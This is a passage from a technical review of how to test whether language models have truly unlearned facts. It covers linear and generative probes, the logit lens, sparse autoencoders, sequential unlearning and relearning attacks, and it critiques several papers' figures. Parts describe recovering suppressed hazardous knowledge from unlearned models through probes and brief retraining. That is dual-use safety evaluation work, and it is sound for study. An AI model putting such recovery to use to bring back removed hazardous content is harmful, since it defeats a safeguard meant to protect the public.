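LUNAR's zeros are also odd, because LUNAR works by redirecting hidden states. Mahmood and colleagues may have measured a layer below the one that LUNAR edits, where the edit can't change anything. A test that measures drift at only one layer can miss an edit.

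### When a probe learns the answer itself

A linear probe computes a score $w \cdot h + b$ from a hidden state $h$ and predicts "yes" if the score is positive. The tester fits $w$ and $b$ to labelled examples. Since a hidden state often has 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of 4,000 examples perfectly, even a random one. The tester therefore has to judge the probe by its accuracy on new examples.

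Testing a probe on new questions about the same people it was trained on does not show that the model still encodes facts about them. Suppose you want to know whether an unlearned model still encodes the genres of 20 authors it was meant to forget. You train a probe on 15 questions about each author, labelled "horror" or "not horror", and test it on five more. The probe could succeed just by linking Stephen King's name to the label you supplied. The genre information would then come from the probe's training labels, and the model might encode nothing beyond the name in the prompt.

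Holding out whole authors prevents this. The probe is trained on some forgotten authors and tested on others, so it needs a feature that all horror writers share. Training on forgotten authors is better than training on remembered ones, because unlearning may have moved the forgotten authors' hidden states to a region where a probe trained on remembered authors no longer works.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed another check in 2019, the control task. In this example, you would assign each author a random genre, use it for every question about that author, and train a second probe on these labels. The hidden states can't encode the random genres, so the second probe can only learn them by memorising. If accuracy is 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones, the first probe's result is very little evidence about the model.

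Neither check replaces a reference model that was never taught about the author. A probe may predict the author's genre from the nationality of the name or the wording of the question, and it would do this equally well on the reference model.

### A signature of memorised text

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, look for a general sign that a model has memorised a passage. They use texts that models often recite word for word, such as software licences, so their results concern passages, not entities. Each memorised text has a paraphrase in the same style that the model can't recite. To get more examples, they place 24 neutral openings before each text. They then train a probe to tell memorised texts from paraphrases, leaving out one pair at a time for testing.

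Rupa and Andy's most useful control is a second probe that separates two sets of paraphrases, neither of which the model has memorised. In the middle layers, its accuracy reached about 0.7 on GPT-2 Medium and 0.8 on Mistral 7B, so differences in wording alone can produce high accuracy. They subtract this accuracy from that of the first probe. Averaged over layers, the difference is 0.35 for Pythia-70M (a small model with public training data), 0.19 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.30 for Mistral 7B.

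Only part of the gap comes from memory. A Pythia model with random weights, which can't have memorised anything, still had an average gap of 0.19, compared with 0.32 for the trained model on the same seven passages. The deeper layers give better evidence of memorisation. In the last layer, the gap was −0.04 for the random model and 0.24 for the trained one.

Rupa and Andy then tested whether unlearning removes the signature. For the cleanest comparison, they trained a tiny model to memorise nine secrets and built a never-taught reference model that saw the same prompts with a different random continuation each time. They then trained the first model to imitate the reference's outputs until the probability of the secrets fell from 0.98 to 0.00003. The probe's best accuracy was 0.92 on the imitating model and 0.66 on the reference. Two models with nearly the same behaviour can therefore differ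 clearly in their hidden states. Assuming that an ignorant model would score 0.5 would have overstated the difference.

However, the probe only identifies which prompts the model once memorised and does not recover the secrets. A high score means that unlearning left a trace, but the secrets themselves may be gone.

A low score proves even less, because a probe can miss text that the model knows almost perfectly. Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia-70M on a new string until it gave each token a probability of about 99%. The probe that recognised naturally memorised texts scored the string at chance in all but one layer, and barely above chance there. TOFU also teaches its facts through fine-tuning, so a probe trained on knowledge from the original training may miss them too.

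### Removing what the probe reads

Rupa and Andy also train models to lose the signature. Their method, probe-geometry alignment (PGA), finds the direction $\hat{w}_d$ that the probe reads at each layer $d$ and penalises the difference between a memorised text and its control along that direction:

$$\big(\hat{w}_d^\top [h_d(\text{memorised}) - h_d(\text{control})]\big)^2$$

PGA refits the direction every 25 steps because training changes it. On Pythia-70M, PGA cut the probability of each memorised token to about 1/26 of its earlier value on average, while perplexity on other text rose by 13%.

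A new probe then scored 0.000 at the last layer, meaning it got every held-out text wrong. This does not show complete erasure, because a probe without any information would score about 0.5. Reversing the new probe's answers would make them all correct. Rupa and Andy therefore report the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy, which is 1.000 here. They conclude that PGA reversed the signal instead of removing it.

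Leave-one-out testing offers another explanation. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between memorised text $i$ and its control. If training makes the differences cancel out, so that $\sum_i \delta_i = 0$, then for any held-out pair $j$

$$\sum_{i \ne j} \delta_i = -\delta_j$$

A probe that follows the average difference in the remaining pairs will point in exactly the wrong direction for any held-out pair $j$. Reversing its answers would work on these seven pairs but not on a new passage. A test on memorised passages that PGA had not trained on would distinguish between the two explanations.

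The small pool makes these scores noisy. Pythia's last-layer score is 0.929 both before unlearning and after gradient ascent and NPO, which is consistent with 13 correct answers out of 14. When Rupa and Andy shuffled the labels and took the best of five layers, 5% of the shuffles also reached that score. The comparison of unlearning methods on Pythia is therefore weaker evidence than the experiment with the nine secrets.

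PGA's success also depends on which hidden states the probe reads. PGA constrains only the last token's hidden state, and a new probe that averaged the hidden states of all tokens still scored 0.91 to 0.96 in layers three to five. When Rupa and Andy extended the penalty to these averages, the score dropped to about 0.55, but the best non-linear classifier still reached 0.70 to 0.79. These higher figures may be partly luck, since each is the best score from eight kinds of classifier on the same few passages.

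### What the output layer would read earlier on

The logit lens needs no training, so it can't learn the answers. The tester takes a hidden state $h_\ell$ from a middle layer, normalises it as the model would at the end, and multiplies it by the model's own output matrix $W$:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)$$

The result shows which token the model would rank first if it stopped at that layer. If "King" ranks first at layer 20 but another surname ranks first at the last layer, the later layers are suppressing an answer that the earlier layers had produced.

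Failing to find a fact with the lens is weak evidence that it was removed, because early layers may store the fact in a form that only later layers convert into words. Like the output layer, the lens also cannot detect directions that raise every logit equally.

Yamashita and colleagues apply this idea to people a model has been trained to forget. They give Llama 3.1 8B only a person's name, take the hidden state of the name's last token, and project it onto the vocabulary with the embedding matrix. The attribute rate is the share of the top 50 tokens that appear in a list of words drawn from passages about the person. For 20 RWKU targets, they ran gradient ascent until the models answered none of the questions about the target, or for 200 epochs if the score never reached zero. The attribute rate was almost unchanged, so a model can stop answering nearly all questions about a person while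 its hidden states keep nearly the same associations.

The attribute rate is a rough measure. The last token of "Stephen King" is also an ordinary word, and some of the words the model associates with it could appear in a passage about the novelist by coincidence. But this would affect the original model as well, so it doesn't explain why gradient ascent made so little difference.

### Comparing a forgotten person with a stranger

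Yamashita's team uses a sparse autoencoder to compare a target with made-up names. This separate network rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each position in the list is called a latent, and many latents respond to something a person can recognise.

For each latent $j$ at layer $\ell$, they count how often it is active for known names and for unknown ones, and take the difference:

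$$s_{\ell,j} = r^{\text{known}}_{\ell,j} - r^{\text{unknown}}_{\ell,j}$$

A latent that responds to 90% of known names and 20% of unknown ones scores 0.7. Latents above 0.4 count as signs of familiarity, and those below −0.4 as signs of unfamiliarity. Unlearning lowers the activations of the familiarity latents and raises those of the unfamiliarity latents whenever the target's name appears in the input.

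After gradient ascent, the familiarity latents were somewhat less active, but the unfamiliarity latents were not more active, so the model still didn't process the name as it would an unfamiliar one. Yamashita's method changed both groups, which is unsurprising because its training loss acts on the same kind of latent. Its lower attribute rate in the middle and deeper layers is better evidence, since the loss doesn't include that measure.

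Failing to recognise a name is also a limited form of forgetting. The latents show whether the model recognises a name, not which facts it holds. Yamashita's team reads them at the last token of that name, so the test doesn't cover questions that leave the name out, such as one about the novelist who wrote *Carrie*. In the main experiment, where training stopped before it did much damage to other knowledge, Llama still answered 46.8% of RWKU's questions about the targets correctly, down from 81.1%. The method still works better than its rivals, as gradient ascent left at least 65.5% answered correctly.

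### Decoders trained at each layer

A generative probe can write out a whole answer, where a linear probe can only choose a label. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh and colleagues freeze the unlearned model and train a new output matrix $W^{(\ell)}$ for each layer, starting from a copy of the model's own. For a question $q$ with answer $a$, they minimise

$$-\sum_t \log P_{W^{(\ell)}}\big(a_t \mid R^{(\ell)}(q, a_{<t})\big)$$

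where $R^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ after the question and the answer so far. They train on 80% of the forget set, for up to 50 passes with early stopping, and have the probe write answers to the other 20%.

They tested three benchmarks:

- TOFU, with Llama 3.2 1B and the methods NPO, SimNPO and RMU.
- MUSE's news articles, with Llama 2 7B and the methods gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, SURE (designed to survive compression of the weights) and SAM (a version of NPO designed to resist retraining).
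- The biology part of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, with Zephyr 7B and the methods gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO and RMU.

For almost every method tested on TOFU, the probes recovered more answers than the model's output gave. On the news articles, the probes recovered text and facts from several layers, and for factual questions every method leaked more in the final layers than in the output. On WMDP, three methods leaked almost nothing in the output, but the probes still recovered hazardous content.

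On WMDP, the results also depended on the type of probe. RMU looked best on multiple-choice questions because it had the lowest accuracy (31.2%, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO), and earlier linear probes had found little in its hidden states. But the generative probe recovered more from RMU than from the other two methods. A multiple-choice probe reads one letter at one position, and a method can disrupt that without affecting the rest of the answer.

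One question, based on a news article about Elton John, asked which year Paul O'Grady hosted John and David Furnish's stag party. After NPO, the model answered "2004", but the probe at layer 28 gave the correct answer, "2005". After SAM and SimNPO, the model's output was also wrong and the probe again gave 2005. The example is ambiguous, because a model that had never seen the article could work out the year if it knew from other texts that John and Furnish entered a civil partnership in December 2005.

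The same doubt applies to the overall results because Reisizadeh's team does not report probing a retrained model, although both TOFU and MUSE make this possible.

The probes could also learn facts about the authors from their own training data. For Llama 3.2 1B, the output matrix has about 263 million entries. On TOFU, an 80/20 split by question leaves about 16 training questions for each author. Answers about one author often overlap, for instance when several mention the parents' professions, so a probe could learn such a detail from a training answer and repeat it in a test answer. Holding out whole authors would prevent this but make the task harder, since the probe could use only what the model itself holds about the new author.

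It is also unclear how well the models had passed the output tests. On TOFU, the original model's answers implied the correct one 26.7% of the time, and after unlearning they still did so 15.6% to 18.6% of the time. For the news articles, the score on factual questions fell from 63.7 to between 38.7 and 53.4. In both cases, the outputs showed that the models had not forgotten. The output and probe results differed much more for reciting articles, where the output score fell from 56.3 to 0.3 with NPO and to 0.0 with SURE and SAM, but the probes still recovered text.

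### Training against the decoder

Reisizadeh and colleagues turn their probe into an unlearning method called PARS (probe-adversarial representation suppression). It alternates between two opponents. Decoders at several layers learn to recover the forget set from the hidden states, and the model learns to make them fail:

$$\min_\theta \Big[\mathcal{L}_f(\theta) + \alpha \mathcal{L}_r(\theta) - \frac{\beta}{|L_p|}\,\mathcal{L}_p\big(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)\big)\Big]$$

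$\mathcal{L}_f$ is the NPO loss, $\mathcal{L}_r$ is the loss on the retain set, and $\mathcal{L}_p$ is the loss of the best decoders $\phi^*$ at the chosen layers $L_p$. Because of the minus sign, the total loss falls when the decoders do worse. Training takes two hours longer than with NPO and needs an estimated 15% to 50% more memory.

In the stag-party example, the layer-28 probe of the PARS model produced "2 Silicon Valley techies", and the model's output was "2012". This looks like a success in both the hidden states and the output, but layer 28 is one of the four layers that PARS trained against for these articles. A fairer test would use another layer or another kind of decoder, given the result when a new probe averaged over tokens that PGA had not constrained.

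PARS improved the output scores modestly. On TOFU, the share of answers that implied the correct one fell to 13.0%, compared with 15.6% for SimNPO, the next best method. When the testers drew 64 samples per question, leakage was 73.7%, compared with 75.9% for NPO and 84.3% for the original model. The paper's own table therefore shows a reduction in leakage of about 13%, but its introduction claims 82.7%, as well as perfect forgetting on the first measure. Brief retraining also recovers less article text after PARS.

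PARS's score on Min-K%++ may also be a warning sign. Min-K%++ measures how expected a text's least likely tokens are to the model, and a lower score suggests less memorisation. On TOFU's forget set, the original model scores −1.8, the other methods −3.1 to −6.3, and PARS −104.6. Reisizadeh's team counts this as an advantage, but a model that had merely never read about the authors in the forget set would hardly assign such low probabilities to ordinary sentences about them. The extreme score suggests that PARS makes these sentences far less probable than ignorance would, which could let an observer work out whom the developer tried to erase.

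### Does the model use what a probe can read?

A probe shows that information is present in the hidden state, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, you have to change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes.

Rupa and Andy did this with the memorisation signature. They took the direction $\hat{w}$ that their probe reads at layer four of Pythia-70M and removed it as the model ran:

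$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

The probe's gap at that layer fell from 0.64 to 0.16, but the model kept reproducing the texts. The probability of each memorised token fell by at most 11% on average, and later layers partly rebuilt the signature. The model evidently didn't depend on this direction to recall the text. In the tiny model with nine secrets, too, changes in recall didn't match changes in the signature. Applying the penalty only to the three attention heads most responsible for recall removed the secrets from the output as thoroughly as full PGA did, but left more of the signature readable by the probe.

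If a sound probe recovers a fact, that refutes the claim that the hidden states no longer encode the fact, whether or not the model uses it. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that users can't get the fact by asking, since only someone with the weights can attach a new output layer.

The generative probes haven't been tested this way. To check whether the model could still use a year contained in NPO's layer-28 hidden state, a tester could replace the relevant part of that state with the same part from a model trained on an altered article, with 2003 in place of 2005. If the output then moved towards 2003, the later layers would still be using the date. If only the probe's answer changed, the date would be present in the hidden state but would not affect the output.

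## Tests that unlearn again or train further

An unlearned model rarely stays unchanged, because new erasure requests call for more unlearning and anyone who has the weights can train it on other data. Either change might bring back knowledge that the first round of unlearning suppressed without removing. Testers therefore make such changes deliberately and then ask the model about the forgotten entities again.

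In sequential unlearning, a developer unlearns one batch of entities, then another, and tests both batches each time. Write $s_{b,t}$ for the model's score on questions about batch $b$ after round $t$, where $t=0$ is the original model and a high score means that the model still gives the facts. Two differences matter most:

$$\text{return of batch 1} = s_{1,2} - s_{1,1}, \qquad \text{spillover onto batch 2} = s_{2,0} - s_{2,1}$$

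A positive return means unlearning the second batch brought back facts about the first. Positive spillover means the model lost facts about the second batch before anyone tried to unlearn that batch. Testers also track utility, the model's score on knowledge it should keep, because small amounts of damage can add up over many rounds.

### Ten people in two batches

Mahmood and colleagues ran a two-round test of ERUF with ten famous people. After round 2, the model named none of the ten. In the table, "mentions" is the SMR and "mass" is the probability behind EL10, in millionths.

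| Person | Mentions before | Mentions after round 1 | Mass before | Mass after round 1 | Mass after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariana Grande | 83% | 0% | 48.6 | 5.4 | 0.002 |
| Barack Obama | 67% | 0% | 24.7 | 17.4 | 0.2 |
| Beyoncé | 83% | 0% | 28.0 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Muhammad Ali | 83% | 0% | 41.1 | 202 | 0.01 |
| Stephen Hawking | 83% | 0% | 9.6 | 23.0 | 1.8 |
| **Batch 1 average** | 80% | 0% | 30.4 | 50.7 | 1.6 |
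| Angelina Jolie | 83% | 33% | 14.8 | 9.7 | 0.6 |
| Gordon Ramsay | 83% | 50% | 49,600 | 48,900 | 0.03 |
| Kanye West | 83% | 67% | 0.8 | 16.3 | 0.03 |
| Steve Jobs | 67% | 50% | 17.6 | 5.9 | 0.03 |
| Taylor Swift | 83% | 83% | 0.9 | 19.2 | 0.005 |
| **Batch 2 average** | 80% | 57% | 9,930 | 9,790 | 0.1 |

Counting mentions showed no return of information about batch 1. But the test used only about six prompts per person, so any one person's true mention rate could plausibly be as high as 39%.

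Mentions of batch 2 fell from 80% to 57%, or by seven answers out of 30, while ERUF was unlearning other people. Jolie lost the most, going from five mentions in six answers to two. The drop looks more like a growing reluctance to answer questions about celebrities in general than spillover to similar people. Spillover to similar people should have reduced mentions of West and Swift the most, since batch 1 contains two other pop stars, but West lost one mention and Swift lost none. The counts are too small to be sure, and testing famous people who were in neither batch would have helped to settle it.

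In round 1, batch 1's average token mass rose by two thirds while its mentions fell to zero, so the result would count as obfuscation under ERUF's own scheme. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that the model stops naming people before its internal representation of them collapses. But the rise comes almost entirely from Ali, whose mass grew fivefold, while the average for the other four fell by about half. Ramsay similarly accounts for nearly all of the batch 2 average, so it barely moved even though the masses for West and Swift rose about twentyfold from very low levels.

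In round 2, the average mass for batch 1 fell by 97%. If Mahmood's team trained only on batch 2 in that round, then unlearning five other people lowered the average for batch 1, although unlearning batch 1 itself had not. That would be odd for a method meant to target each person's own signature.

### Did the second adapter replace the first?

How to read the result depends on what happened to the first LoRA adapter. The appendix describes loading "a new adapter trained on a disjoint second batch", while the main text describes adding the second batch. Let $W_0$ be the original weights and $B_1A_1$ and $B_2A_2$ the two adapters. The final model could then be any of these:

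| Final model | What zero mentions of batch 1 would mean |
|---|---|
| $W_0 + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$ | The second round did not undo the first. |
| $W_0 + B_2A_2$ | The first unlearning is gone, and the second adapter silences five people it never targeted. |
| $W_0$ plus one adapter trained on both batches | The model was still training to refuse questions about batch 1, so the test shows little about whether forgetting lasts. |

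Only the first version is a true sequential test. The second version would count against ERUF, because it would mean that the adapter suppresses famous people indiscriminately. The table gives some reason to doubt the second version, since the first adapter cut mentions of untargeted people only from 80% to 57%, and it would be surprising if the second adapter cut them to zero.

The appendix text gives different numbers from the table. In the text, mentions of batch 1 fall from 3.33% to zero, and mentions of batch 2 are already at zero before batch 2 is unlearned, where the table has 57%. The final masses agree, so the text may describe a different run of the first round. If the text is right, unlearning the first five people had already stopped the model from mentioning the other five, and replacement becomes much more plausible.

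Mahmood and colleagues also report that ERUF's second round did no general harm. Loss on harmless prompts fell from 4.7342 to 4.7308 and perplexity from 11.377 to 11.339. Perplexity is normally the exponential of the loss, which would make it about 113.8 and 113.4, so the published values probably have a misplaced decimal point. The change is tiny either way. But harmless prompts on general topics would not reveal that the model had stopped answering questions about Angelina Jolie.

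### How damage builds up over more rounds

Two rounds are too few to show whether damage accumulates. In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) divided 20 TOFU authors into five batches of four and unlearned them one batch at a time from Phi-1.5, a small model with a starting utility of 0.524.

| Utility after each round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
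|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.477 | 0.443 | 0.349 | 0.225 | 0.081 |
| NPO + retain training | 0.482 | 0.447 | 0.381 | 0.309 | 0.184 |
| NPO | 0.484 | 0.468 | 0.465 | 0.426 | 0.382 |
| Task vectors | 0.483 | 0.458 | 0.387 | 0.325 | 0.296 |
| ALKN | 0.513 | 0.485 | 0.463 | 0.458 | 0.453 |

The loss of utility per round grows. NPO with retain training lost 0.04 in the first round and 0.12 in the fifth. Wuerkaixi and colleagues explain this by spillover, in which earlier rounds make the model partly forget later batches, so unlearning those batches at full strength goes too far. They found that the probability of the right answers for each new batch had already dropped a lot just before they unlearned it. They also unlearned each batch separately from the original model until it had forgotten about as much as in the sequence. Together, these separate runs reduced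 utility less than the sequence did.

Spillover may be unusually strong among TOFU's authors, since Ma and colleagues found that unlearning one fine-tuned author often damages knowledge of the others.

ALKN, the method from Wuerkaixi's team, builds on task vectors but trains less strongly on texts that the model has already partly forgotten. It also steers each round's updates towards weights that earlier rounds left alone, and uses a lower learning rate for weights that they changed. Wuerkaixi and colleagues report a total utility loss of less than 0.06, measured from the end of round 1. Measured from the original model, the loss is 0.07, still far less than for the other methods.

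Utility needs to be read together with forgetting. Plain NPO has the second-best final utility in the table, but its ROUGE score on the forgotten authors was still 0.84 after round 1, well above the score of about 0.35 that Wuerkaixi's team considers sufficient forgetting.

The MUSE benchmark (2024) already included a sustainability test, which unlearns four sets of BBC articles in turn, each time starting from the model the previous request produced. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) applies this test to SimNPO, whose score for retained knowledge fell from 0.475 after the first request to 0.298 after the fourth. Adding a training term that separates the hidden states of forget and retain texts limited the fall to 3%. But the forgetting score then fell with each request, from 0.839 to 0.604, while SimNPO's rose from 0.556 to 1.000. With a weaker version of the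 term, retained knowledge ended lowest, at 0.061.

Real services would face many more requests than these tests include. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, warns that the utility loss per request is often much greater than 3%. Even at 3%, a model would keep only 54% of its utility after 20 requests, because $0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$. One alternative is to unlearn all the requests together each time a new one arrives.

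### Three hundred requests

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, processed 300 unlearning requests in sequence. They used GPT-4o to write 600 texts with personal, copyrighted or harmful content and fine-tuned a model on all of them. They fine-tuned a second model on only the texts to be retained, as a reference that was never taught the others. Their FIT method skips redundant parts of a request, chooses a gentler or harsher unlearning algorithm depending on how sensitive the model is to the text, and changes only the quarter of the layers that matter most for that text.

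Their forgetting score compares the unlearned model with the reference:

$$\text{F.D.} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \left|\frac{F}{F_{\text{ref}}} - 1\right|\right)$$

$F$ combines the probability, the ROUGE score and the token accuracy of the unlearned model's answers about the forget set, and $F_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for the reference. A score of 1 means that the two models match. The retention score uses the same formula on the retain set. On Llama 3 8B, the results were:

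| Method | Forgetting: 60 requests | 180 | 300 | Retention: 60 requests | 180 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| ALKN | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| NPO + KL | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A falling forgetting score doesn't show whether knowledge of the targets is returning, because the score falls when the unlearned model moves away from the reference in either direction. If the reference scores 0.2, unlearned models that score 0.3 and 0.1 both get a forgetting score of 0.5, though 0.3 would suggest that some knowledge remains and 0.1 would suggest overshooting. A model that has collapsed and a model that retains everything both get 0. Gradient ascent's zeros reflect collapse, since it also scored 0.00 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

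FIT's retention score also shows why a general exam is a poor check for accumulated damage. After 300 unlearning requests, the model scored 65.6% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, close to the reference's 66.0%. But its retention score had fallen to 0.71, so it had drifted far from the reference on material much more closely related to what it was forgetting.

### Whether earlier targets come back

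These multi-round studies give much better evidence about lost utility than about whether unlearned targets return. The round-by-round table from Wuerkaixi's team scores each batch only after its own unlearning, and Xu's scores don't separate early requests from late ones. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares its method with retraining over five rounds of 80 TOFU pairs each, and the method's ROUGE on the forget set stays close to the retrained model's. This is encouraging, but an average over the whole forget set could hide a return of the first batch. A tester would need to report every batch after every round, as Mahmood's team did for two.

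There is a plausible way for earlier targets to return. Suppose that $L_1$ is the loss that a developer minimised to unlearn the first batch, and that the second round changes the weights $\theta$ by a small amount $\Delta$. Then

$$L_1(\theta + \Delta) \approx L_1(\theta) + \nabla L_1(\theta) \cdot \Delta$$

If the last term is positive, the second round partly reverses the first. Training on the retain set could cause this, because it improves the model on the kinds of text that the first round made it worse at. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) therefore removes the part of each update that would interfere with earlier deletions, during both retain training and unlearning.

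*ICCU* (2026) also requires the final model to behave the same whatever order the requests arrive in. Checking this in the ERUF test would mean running it again with Jolie's batch first. If the final model's behavior on Jolie and Swift then differed from the first run, the order would matter, and a result from a single order could not support a general claim.

If unlearned facts return during a later unlearning round, that is strong evidence that the earlier unlearning only suppressed them. If neither the forget set nor the retain set for that round contains the facts, and they are too specific to guess, they must have been in the weights all along. When the facts don't return, that is weaker evidence that they were erased, because the new round may also teach the model to refuse more questions.

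### Retraining on some of the forgotten facts

A relearning test pushes in the opposite direction, by training the model to answer again. Deeb and Roger introduced a careful version in 2024:

1. Divide the target facts into two sets, so that knowing one set doesn't help anyone guess the other.
2. Unlearn both sets.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on the first set.
4. Test it on the second.

For facts that models had learned in their original training, this recovered 88% of the accuracy from before unlearning. One of their datasets pairs twentieth-century events with the years they happened. Learning the year of one event tells you almost nothing about the year of another, so a large recovery is hard to explain as new learning. The size of the split varies, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) trains on 80% of the facts and tests on the remaining 20%, while RepSelect's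 attacker gets half of the passages.

Facts about one person are harder to separate. A model retrained on Stephen King's birthplace can infer his home state, and one retrained on the plot of *The Shining* can guess his genre. Splitting by person avoids most of this, for example by unlearning ten novelists, retraining on five and testing on the other five. But this tests something slightly different, because a model may learn to answer questions about King again while still refusing questions about the other novelists.

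Further training can bring back an answer even when the training texts don't contain it. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), the attacker trains the model on part of the forget set that never mentions a keyword, such as the title of a book. The keyword came back in more than 70% of cases when the unlearning was shallow, but became harder to recover as the unlearning went further. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark unrelated to the BLUR-NPO method, varies how closely the training texts relate to the forgotten material, while leaving out what the model would need to answer the test questions.

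Some methods resist retraining fairly well. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) unlearned facts on five topics, retrained on two of them, and tested the other three. The model answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 training steps and 9 of 60 after 1,000. In a test within a single topic, the model was retrained on ten questions and answered only one of the other ten correctly. With so few questions, though, that result is compatible with a true rate of almost 40%.

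### What a never-taught model would learn

If unlearned information returns after further training, the test needs a control, because the training itself supplies information about the subject and may also teach the model the format of the answers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes much of the recovery to texts that share sentence structure with the forgotten ones, and uses a model retrained without the target as the ideal. A model that has never seen the target should not produce it after the same extra training.

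Let $u_k$ be the unlearned model's accuracy on the test facts after $k$ training steps, and $r_k$ the never-taught reference's accuracy after the same training. Then

$$\text{excess recovery} = (u_k - u_0) - (r_k - r_0)$$

If the unlearned model goes from 5% to 45% and the reference model from 5% to 20%, 15 points of the unlearned model's 40-point gain could come from new learning or better guessing. The other 25 points suggest that knowledge survived.

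*UNO* (2025) briefly trains unlearned image generators on 20 examples of the forgotten class. The unlearned models then produced the forgotten class less often than a retrained model given the same examples when the images were handwritten digits, but all of them produced it more often when the images were photographs of celebrities. Without the retrained model as a control, both results would look like partial recovery. However, each figure comes from a single run, and image generators may not behave like language models.

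A model can also resist relearning because it is broken. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) has a separate category for models that permanently lose both the knowledge they should forget and the knowledge they should keep. To check for this, a tester could teach the original and unlearned models some facts about an invented person. If the unlearned model learns them much more slowly, its resistance to relearning King's facts is weak evidence that it forgot him.

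Mahmood and colleagues don't report a relearning test for ERUF, and they accept that heavy adversarial fine-tuning might recover more. Such a test would be particularly informative because ERUF trains the model to prefer refusals. If training on a few ordinary answers about Beyoncé made the model answer questions about Ariana Grande, the facts about Grande were probably still in the model.

### PARS after 75 steps

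PARS, which trains a model against decoders that read its hidden states, should make relearning harder if it really removes information. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested this on MUSE's news articles. They trained each unlearned model on a small part of the forget set for 75 steps of four examples each, then scored it on the forget set. The original model scored 63.7 on factual questions and 56.3 on reciting the articles.

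| Method | Facts: before retraining | Facts: after | Share of lost score regained | Reciting: before | Reciting: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 53.4 | 57.1 | 36% | 22.5 | 73.2 |
| NPO | 41.3 | 50.1 | 39% | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| SimNPO | 47.1 | 52.7 | 34% | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| SURE | 38.7 | 49.5 | 43% | 0.0 | 39.5 |
| SAM | 42.3 | 50.1 | 36% | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| PARS | 40.1 | 45.3 | 22% | 0.9 | 26.8 |

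The fourth column divides the gain from retraining by what the model had lost through unlearning. This matters for gradient difference, which has the smallest gain in points, 3.7, only because it had forgotten the least. PARS regained the smallest share and had the lowest final scores on both measures. Reisizadeh and colleagues overstate its advantage over SAM, which also aims to resist retraining. They claim reductions of 61% for reciting and 19% for facts, but their table gives 35% and 10%.

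The test also mixes recovered knowledge with newly taught knowledge, because the forget set includes the examples used for retraining. After gradient difference and SimNPO, the retrained models reproduced the articles better than the original model had, and at least that improvement over the original must come from the new training. A split like Deeb and Roger's would separate the two effects, and retraining the never-taught reference model for the same 75 steps would show how much a model could learn from the retraining alone. Reisizadeh's team reports neither, so the results are better evidence that PARS slows relearning than that it removed the facts.

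On TOFU, PARS leaked less than NPO before retraining, but after 75 steps of retraining the two leaked equally, with 20.4% of each model's answers implying the correct one.

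## Checking the tests on models whose contents are known

A test of forgetting can wrongly pass a model that still holds the facts, or wrongly fail one that never learned them. Testers cannot detect either error by running the test only on unlearned models, because nobody knows for certain what those models contain. They also need to run it on anchors, which are models built so that testers know in advance whether the facts are present, absent or suppressed.

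### Models that learned the facts and models that never did

The simplest way to check a test is to run it on models that have not been unlearned. For *OpenUnlearning* (2025), Dorna, Mekala and colleagues trained 30 versions of Llama 3.2 1B on material about 20 TOFU authors, and another 30 on similar material without those authors. They checked how well 12 output scores separated the two groups. ROUGE had an AUROC of 0.79, which means that if you pick one model from each group, the one trained without the material about the authors will match the reference answers better about one time in five.

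*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) extended this check to 20 metrics. The paper's own metric, the unlearning depth score (UDS), scored highest, at 0.971. The truth ratio, which underlies TOFU's forget quality, scored 0.947, the logit lens 0.927, and a measure of how similar two models' hidden states are only 0.648.

UDS copies hidden states from one model into another. While the original model reads a question and its answer, the tester replaces its hidden states at layer $l$ with those of the never-taught reference and records how far the answer's log-probability falls, $\Delta^{\text{ref}}_l$. The tester then does the same with the unlearned model's hidden states, which gives $\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l$. The score for a question is

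$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ref}}_l \cdot \mathrm{clip}\big(\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l / \Delta^{\text{ref}}_l,\, 0,\, 1\big)}{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ref}}_l}$$

The sums cover only layers where the reference's states make a noticeable difference. If those states lower the answer's score by 4 units at some layer and the unlearned model's states lower it by 1, the ratio is 0.25, and most of the knowledge is still there. UDS needs no trained probe because the original model's later layers decode the states.

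UDS also gives sensible scores to models that know only part of the forget set. Models trained without half of the set scored 0.46 to 0.50, and models trained without a tenth of it scored 0.10 to 0.15. A model trained without any of it scored 1.000, but this isn't evidence that UDS works, since that model is the reference.

None of the 60 models in these comparisons contained suppressed knowledge. A high AUROC shows that a test can distinguish a model with accessible knowledge of the authors from one without any, but the test could still miss suppressed knowledge.

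### Three anchors

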